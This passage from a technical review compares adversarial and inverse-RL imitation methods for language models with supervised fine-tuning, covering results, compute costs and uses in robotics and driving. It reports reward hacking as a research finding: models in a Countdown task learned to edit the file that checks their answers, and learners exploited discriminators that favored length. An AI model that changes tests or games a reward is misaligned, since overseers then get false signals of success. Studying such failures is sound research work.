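Three of the changes removed most or all of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which scored 35.7%. A critic that couldn't reason output a tie every time, which gave the learner no useful signal. Without the record, the learner cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected.

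*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning to try to learn which steps are good. A discriminator gives each token in a solution a probability D of belonging to sound reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). The paper compares rewards that use only the last token, every 15th token or every token.

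The discriminator is trained to treat a learner's solution as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and as negative otherwise. Expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors also count as negative. If all expert solutions were labelled positive and all the learner's negative, the discriminator could rely on style. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason).

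| Data | Model | SFT | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
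| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The last-token reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows. Its gains on GSM8K were large, but elsewhere it led by at most 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error of about two points. Rewarding every token was unstable, and in one case accuracy fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues explain that each misjudged token adds noise to the reward.

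Most of the benefit came from checking the final answer. In a test on GSM8K with a smaller model, accuracy was 31% when the discriminator only separated expert solutions from the learner's, and 56% when its labels depended on whether a solution's answer matched the expert's. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. The method is therefore closer to learning from a verifier than to matching the expert's distribution.

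The learned reward was also useful after training. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, choosing the one with the highest reward was better than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4%.

### Adding a discriminator to a verifiable reward

If tests can establish correctness, a discriminator can concentrate on everything the tests leave out. *Right in the Right Way* introduces a method for this, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), whose reward is

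r(y) = D(φ(y)) if y passes the check, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ(y) describes the output y and may be the text itself or a summary of it, and D is a discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote y. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass.

Let a be the learner's pass rate, p(z) the distribution of descriptions z among its passing outputs, and ρ(z) the distribution among the demonstrations. As in GAIL, the best discriminator is D(z) = ρ(z)/[ρ(z) + p(z)], so the expected reward is

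a · Σ_z p(z)ρ(z) / [p(z) + ρ(z)].

The sum is 1/2 if the distributions are equal and 0 if they do not overlap. With the log-odds reward, the sum would be −KL(p ‖ ρ), which is negative whenever the distributions differ. Passing more tests could then lower the learner's total reward.

Multiplying the rewards gives a wrong answer zero reward, but a learner can still increase its average reward by matching human style more closely while getting fewer answers right. Suppose people fix 90% of bugs with a small edit and 10% by rewriting the program. A learner that passes the tests 80% of the time but rewrites the program for 90% of bugs receives an average reward of 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144. A learner that passes only half the time but uses small edits and rewrites as often as people do receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

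The VARL team compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on the check alone. For bug fixing, they used 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. VARL raised the pass rate from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as people's. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone reached a similar pass rate but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. Supervised fine-tuning kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy much.

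For stories, the tests were replaced by a language model judge that compared each story with a human one. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate.

The third task was a version of Countdown in which the model could also edit the file that tested its answer. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the test result soon learned to change the test. Even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, the hacking rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with a hacking rate of about 1%. Its hacking rate began to rise early in training but soon fell, probably because the discriminator had learned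 to recognize the altered tests.

In this task, 10% of the demonstrations contained hacking, and exact matching would have reproduced that rate. If the learner hacked less often than the demonstrators, an ideal discriminator would give hacked outputs a higher reward than honest ones. VARL's 1% rate is better, but the theory of distribution matching doesn't explain it. Expecting the same protection would be risky when the demonstrators' bad habits are more common or harder to recognize.

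Without the check, the discriminator didn't raise accuracy in bug fixing and only slightly improved true accuracy on Countdown. The VARL paper concludes that demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but correctness only implicitly. RARO's discriminator did improve accuracy, but it could reason about the problem and compare the learner's answer with an expert's, whereas VARL's was a classifier that judged one output at a time. Removing either ability from RARO's discriminator eliminated most of RARO's advantage, so the two results are consistent.

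### Choosing what to match

A discriminator's input also determines what the learner imitates. When VARL's discriminator received complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the learner's stories swung back and forth. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the judge's reward.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator much further. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each answer by eight numbers: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, and the shares of several topics. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward is log D. Each term has a visible weight, so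 a person can see which terms raise or lower the reward.

This is close to moment matching. With equal numbers of expert and learner answers, the regression gives every term a weight of zero exactly when the expert and learner averages agree for all 44 terms. The reward is then constant, even if the answers still differ in ways the eight numbers don't describe.

Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3B model to answer either adults or children, using demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for both audiences. Each audience had its own discriminator. A separate judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates, excluding ties.

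| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward, without SFT | 72.4% | – |
| SFT, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning, but it improved a model that had already been fine-tuned. With 500, PARED alone did better than supervised fine-tuning, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly. The theory of small reward classes predicts this pattern, because matching eight numbers takes less data than matching a whole style of writing but captures less of what the expert does.

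PARED also had an advantage over fine-tuning because it used helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27B model. Without prior fine-tuning, the unweighted average of those two scores worked as well as the learned reward, so the demonstrations seem to have added little. After fine-tuning, the average made the model worse while PARED improved it, so at that stage the demonstrations did contain useful information about how to weigh the features. DPO's result was close to PARED's, and their intervals overlap.

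The reward was less effective when it was used only to choose among 16 answers by another model. The selected answer beat a random one in 58.2% of decided comparisons, although the discriminator was good at telling expert answers from the model's. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

If the features are fixed, the learner can also be trained without a discriminator, as in energy-based fine-tuning (Jelassi and colleagues, 2026). Wiliński and colleagues describe this method as matching conditional moments of a frozen language model's representations. The frozen model computes numerical features φ(y) from each answer y, and the method aims to make their average for each prompt the same for the learner as for the expert.

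The reward follows from the squared distance between the averages. Let μ_E and μ_π be the expert's and learner's average features for a prompt, and let L = ‖μ_E − μ_π‖². The direction that reduces L fastest is

−∇L = 2(μ_E − μ_π) · ∇μ_π = E_π[2φ(y) · (μ_E − μ_π) · ∇ log P_π(y)].

The second step uses ∇μ_π = E_π[φ(y) ∇ log P_π(y)]. The result is an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

r(y) = 2φ(y) · (μ_E − μ_π).

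Suppose the only feature is whether a story contains dialogue, and 60% of the expert's stories do, compared with 90% of the learner's. A story with dialogue then gets a reward of 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6, and one without gets 0. Once the learner's share falls to 60%, every story gets 0. In the moment-matching game, μ_E − μ_π is the direction in which a critic limited to weighted sums of the features would find the largest difference between expert and learner. The formula therefore gives the critic's best response without any training.

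Most datasets have only one expert answer y_E per prompt. With N answers y_1, …, y_N from the learner, an unbiased estimate of the reward for y_i is

2φ(y_i) · φ(y_E) − [2/(N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} φ(y_i) · φ(y_j).

The first term rewards resemblance to the expert's answer, and the second penalizes resemblance to the learner's other answers, which discourages the learner from giving the same answer every time.

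Feature matching removes the instability of training two models against each other, but the learner can only correct differences that appear in the feature averages. Suppose length is the only feature, and half of the expert's answers are short and half are long. A learner that always writes medium-length answers would match the expert's average. Adding squared length as a feature, as PARED does, would reveal the difference. A frozen model's features are far richer, but someone still has to choose them in advance. *Right in the Right Way* makes the same point in favor of discriminators, which can learn to detect whatever currently distinguishes the learner's output from the expert's.

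### Quality and errors over length

These methods train on the learner's own text, so they might reduce compounding errors. Testing this requires measuring how the gap to the expert changes as the output gets longer. The main results for GAD, RARO, VARL and PARED are averages over whole test sets, which a method could improve by making every sentence a little better without changing how errors accumulate.

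RARO's experiments come closest to varying the length. On Countdown, the RARO team changed the number of tokens that the model could use for reasoning. (The result for 4,096 tokens comes from the model trained with 2,048.)

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| RARO | 33.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 61.3% |

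With 256 tokens, supervised fine-tuning did better than RARO. RARO's accuracy then rose as its reasoning got longer, whereas we would expect it to fall if errors compounded. In one example, the model tried 19 wrong combinations, rejected each, and found a correct one on the twentieth attempt. The reward depends only on the final answer, so these mistakes used tokens but did not lower the reward.

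But the table doesn't compare how the two methods' errors accumulate. The fine-tuned model answers without searching, so extra tokens make no difference to it. The puzzles are also equally hard throughout the table. A larger token budget gives the learner more chances to solve the same problem, so it isn't equivalent to the longer horizon in the theory, which adds chances to fail.

Fanconi and colleagues tested whether a learned reward could locate errors within a solution by inserting one mistake into a correct solution and finding the sharpest drop in the reward. The drop was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. Such a reward could help researchers measure compounding errors by checking whether one mistake makes another more likely. This experiment couldn't test that because the rest of each solution stayed unchanged.

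The most suggestive evidence comes from VARL's stories. After supervised fine-tuning, they lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops, which the VARL paper attributes to small errors that compound. Training with the discriminator alone, on the same human stories and without a judge, kept the model's stories close to the human distribution and slightly improved the win rate, while fine-tuning lowered it. We would expect this if on-policy training prevented compounding, but a single score per story can't show when the quality began to fall. If compounding was the cause, the two models' opening paragraphs should be about equally good, and the gap between them should widen as the stories go on.

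## Why supervised cloning remains the usual choice

In most recent comparisons on language models, methods that match the expert's distribution scored higher than supervised fine-tuning, yet most developers still rely on cloning. "Cloning wins" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that cloning gives better results from the same demonstrations, that it gives better results for the same cost, or that every other method needs it as a first stage.

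### Results from the same demonstrations

Cloning gave better results than the text GANs, but it mostly loses to newer methods such as GAD and RARO, which start from strong pretrained models. PARED, which matches eight features of each answer, had mixed results on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, but Wiliński and colleagues also tried a second model and a second set of prompts. The table gives win rates against each original model, with 4,000 demonstrations.

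| Model | Prompts | SFT | PARED without SFT | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | UltraFeedback | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Cloning beat PARED alone by 6.9 points in the first row and lost to it by 15.6 points in the last row. The UltraFeedback demonstrations came from a different expert model and had no target audience, so the prompts alone may not explain the reversal.

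The ranking also depends on what counts as good imitation. The GAD team found that a student cloned through fine-tuning shared more short word sequences with its teacher than a GAD student did, but GPT-4o rated the GAD student's answers higher.

Nearly all these comparisons come from teams proposing an alternative to cloning, who have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Even so, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that cloning outperforms the alternatives when trained on the same fixed set of demonstrations.

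### The arithmetic of one training step

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token and another 4N to compute the gradients. One supervised pass over an answer of L tokens therefore takes about 6NL operations.

Suppose that an adversarial method, like GAD, samples eight answers per prompt and uses a discriminator as large as the student.

| Operation | Calculation | Cost |
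|---|---|---|
| Student writes eight answers | 8 × 2NL | 16NL |
| Discriminator scores them | 8 × 2NL | 16NL |
| Discriminator trains on eight pairs of answers | 16 × 6NL | 96NL |
| Student trains on its eight answers | 8 × 6NL | 48NL |
| Frozen reference model processes them for the KL penalty | 8 × 2NL | 16NL |
| Total | | 192NL |

The adversarial step takes 32 times as much compute as the supervised one. This estimate assumes that every answer has the same number of tokens and that the student trains on each answer once. It leaves out the prompt and the extra compute that attention needs in long texts. Other designs change the figure considerably.

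| Change to the example | Cost | Multiple of cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Process the expert's answer once for all eight pairs | 150NL | 25 |
| Sample four answers instead of eight | 96NL | 16 |
| Use a discriminator a tenth of the student's size | 91NL | 15 |
| Use a discriminator too small to matter | 80NL | 13 |
| Cut all the adversarial step's texts to a quarter of their length | 48NL | 8 |
| Let the student write 3L tokens of reasoning that the discriminator doesn't read | 432NL | 72 |

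Even a small discriminator can require a lot of compute. PARED's is a logistic regression, but two of its features come from a 27-billion-parameter judge, nine times the size of the 3-billion-parameter student. If the judge reads each of the eight answers only once, that adds 144NL to the step's compute, bringing the total to 37 times what cloning uses.

The GAD team says it compared GAD with fine-tuning under "identical training budgets", meaning three passes over the data for each method. By the count above, fine-tuning takes 18NL of compute per prompt, while GAD's warm-up and two adversarial passes take at least 390NL, about 22 times as much. Using the same compute for cloning would mean 65 passes over the same answers, which would probably overfit.

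The absolute cost can still be modest. Training the 14B student with GAD took 30 hours on 16 H100 processors, which comes to $1,440 at $3 per processor-hour.

The extra training can also reduce total computation if the model is used enough. The 7B student trained with GAD scored about the same as the fine-tuned 14B student, and a model half the size needs half as many operations to write each token. If answers are equally long, the operations saved exceed those spent on the additional training after about 35 million answers. GAD's longer answers would raise that number, but a busy service could still reach it. A developer who will use the model only a few thousand times is better off fine-tuning the 14B model.

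### Waiting for rollouts

Supervised training saves more time than operation counts suggest, because the model processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. A model generating an answer has to finish each token before starting the next, and *History Rhymes* (2025) notes that memory bandwidth limits the speed.

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that writing answers took 65–72% of the time in a reinforcement learning step. In the example without a discriminator, writing accounts for 16NL of the 80NL operations, or 20%. If the measured systems had the same mix of operations, each operation spent on writing took seven to ten times as long as each of the other operations. An adversarial step would then take about 49 to 57 times as long as a cloning step.

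Long reasoning makes this worse. *History Rhymes* reports that rollouts took 84–91% of training time when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. A few slow answers can also hold up a whole batch. In one batch measured in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds.

Cloning avoids these delays because it reuses fixed data, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Speculative decoding, in which a low-compute method drafts several tokens for the model to check together, sped up the whole training step by a factor of only 1.35 to 1.41.

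The discriminator adds less time than the operation count suggests. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats a reward model's scoring time as negligible because the model processes each answer in a single pass. Training a discriminator takes longer, but in *Escaping the Verifier*, a RARO step took only 15% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps because its critic first had to learn what to reward. Still, most of the extra training time over cloning comes from on-policy training in general.

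### Buying more demonstrations

Collecting more data is often the practical alternative to distribution matching. In the PARED experiments, fine-tuning alone on 4,000 demonstrations did much better than fine-tuning followed by PARED on 500. A supervised pass over the larger dataset takes eight times as much compute, but on-policy training with even the smallest discriminator takes 13 times as much.

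When the expert is another language model, a developer can buy additional answers from it without changing the training program. The answers also remain useful for training the next student, whereas a discriminator fitted to one student's mistakes may be of little use for another.

Distribution matching is more attractive when each demonstration takes a specialist several hours or the expert is no longer available, because it replaces scarce demonstrations with computation. Where demonstrations are cheap, it is plausible that cloning performs better for the same total cost, but the experiments discussed here don't test this.

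### Unstable rewards and shortcuts

Cloning is also easier to monitor. Its loss on held-out demonstrations is a fixed measure of fit, although a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. In adversarial training, a higher reward can mean that the student has improved or that the discriminator has worsened. The GAD team therefore chose its final models by GPT-4o's rating and excluded any whose answers were of unacceptable length.

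The discriminator can reward the wrong answers. In one of Ma and colleagues' GAD runs, its accuracy was usually high but fell as low as 41%, which means it then ranked the student's answer above the teacher's more often than not.

A discriminator can also reach high accuracy by detecting a trivial difference between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the student uses them in 10%. A discriminator that checks only for bullet points is right 90% of the time, and it rewards the student for adding them to every answer. *Right in the Right Way* warns that discriminators reading raw text can rely on wordiness, word choice or formatting.

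Wiliński and colleagues could see this happen because PARED's reward has visible weights. The initial discriminator gave long answers a higher reward. When they froze it and trained a fine-tuned student on its reward, the student's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator eventually scored the student's answers higher than the expert's about 92% of the time, but the student's win rate fell from 79.0% to 58.1%.

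Updating the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the discriminator stayed frozen. But removing a feature requires the developer to know which one the student will exploit.

Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability when they alternated between updating the discriminator and the student, so a small set of features may make adversarial training easier to manage. Changing RARO's reward for ties also had little effect, with validation accuracy between 40.2% and 42.0% across the values tested. But RARO's team gave the critic a different share of the training loss in each task, from one half to eight ninths.

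Zhu and Wang's robot experiments show how hard it can be to tell whether a setting works. When they replaced the discriminator's reward with random noise, the success rate during training still peaked at 42%. A promising peak may therefore have nothing to do with imitation. Their on-policy distillation barely improved the student at a low learning rate, so not all of the tuning work comes from adversarial training.

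### Cloning as a first stage

Every adversarial language model described in the previous section started from a pretrained model, and pretraining is behavior cloning on a vast collection of text. ScratchGAN, the main attempt to do without pretraining, assigned real text a much lower probability than a cloned model did. In practice, then, current language models need cloning at the start of training.

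The case for a separate stage of fine-tuning on the expert's demonstrations is weaker. Without this stage, GAD's 7B student still did slightly better on chat prompts than a student trained by ordinary fine-tuning. On the three other sets of prompts, skipping it lowered the GAD student's average only from 50.0 to 49.7. On UltraFeedback, PARED did better without fine-tuning than after it, although the 95% intervals overlap. But these students were instruction-tuned models, so they had already learned how to answer requests.

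In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) produced R1-Zero by training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, without supervised fine-tuning first. R1-Zero learned to solve difficult mathematical problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek-AI therefore first trained its main model, R1, on a small set of worked examples.

Fine-tuning helps because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to one in ten, the group contains a correct answer 57% of the time. Training against a discriminator is similarly difficult when the discriminator can easily recognize all of the student's answers, because small improvements may hardly change their scores.

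### Other uses for the same rollouts

Once developers generate rollouts, adversarial imitation competes mainly with other ways of scoring them, rather than with cloning. Developers can use a verifier, a model of human preferences, or a teacher that evaluates each token. *Right in the Right Way* describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard way to combine demonstrations with rewards.

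A verifier gives an immediate and stable reward, and RARO didn't match reinforcement learning with a verifier on mathematics. A preference model can be wrong, but it is trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. A discriminator learns only which answers came from the expert, so it may penalize harmless differences.

If the teacher's token probabilities are available, on-policy distillation has the further advantage of scoring every token. A 400-token answer gets 400 scores from the teacher but only one from a discriminator like GAD's. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 team found distillation took about a tenth of the processor time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost.

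Recent training recipes follow this pattern. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes one that starts with supervised fine-tuning and then distills more than ten specialist teachers into one student over two rounds. Another, for the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026), trains three specialists by reinforcement learning, combines their skills through supervised fine-tuning on their reasoning, and finishes with more reinforcement learning. The cloning step in the middle takes little compute and transfers what reinforcement learning has found. Neither recipe includes a discriminator trained to separate expert demonstrations from the student's answers.

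How common inverse reinforcement learning is in industry depends on the definition. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, define it to include learning a reward from human preferences, which has been common for years. Learning a reward from demonstrations alone is much less common. Sun and van der Schaar name the lack of reward signals and the need for computing power as two of the main obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning on language models. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the lack of rewards but requires even more computing power.

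Rollouts take even longer to collect on physical robots. Zhu and Wang's method used 76,800 student attempts in simulation. If each took 30 seconds on a physical arm, including resetting the scene, one arm would need to run continuously for 640 hours. Recording the 1,280 teacher trajectories would take about 11 hours at the same pace. The usual approach is therefore to fine-tune a large pretrained model on demonstrations, as in the OpenVLA-OFT model that Zhu and Wang started from.

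Robot developers do train on their models' own attempts. The robotics company Physical Intelligence described one such method in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). After training on demonstrations, the robot practices while people correct some of its mistakes. A second model estimates which actions brought the robot closer to success, and the policy trains on the actions labeled with those estimates. The policy update is still a form of supervised learning, and the extra signal comes from task outcomes and human corrections rather than from a discriminator that compares the robot's behavior with the expert's.

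### Route planning and driving simulation

Rewards learned from demonstrations have had more success in route planning. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward from the routes that people chose and used it to suggest routes worldwide. Exact maximum-entropy methods required too much computation on a road network with hundreds of millions of states, so the team used a stochastic policy for the first part of each route and a faster shortest-path planner for the rest. They report a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

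Driving simulators need artificial road users that behave like real ones, and cloned drivers often collide or leave the road. In *Symphony* (2022), Igl, Kim and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving car company, used a discriminator to discard unrealistic continuations of a simulated drive. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, also at Waymo, used a version of GAIL to train a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Combining the adversarial loss with a cloning loss was still important.

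These papers don't show how much either company's current products depend on the methods, but the tasks share several features. Practice is easy and safe because a computer can search a road map or simulate traffic. Demonstrations are plentiful because people produce them by driving. The tasks also lack a simple automatic test of success, because people don't always prefer the fastest route and a simulated driver can avoid collisions without being realistic.

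Resembling people is also much closer to the actual goal in driving simulation than it is for a mathematical assistant. A simulated driver should hesitate and make mistakes about as often as real drivers do, and a verifier that rewarded perfect driving would remove this behavior. Among uses of language models, the closest case is probably simulating human users to test another system, where a model that always behaved sensibly would also be a poor imitation.
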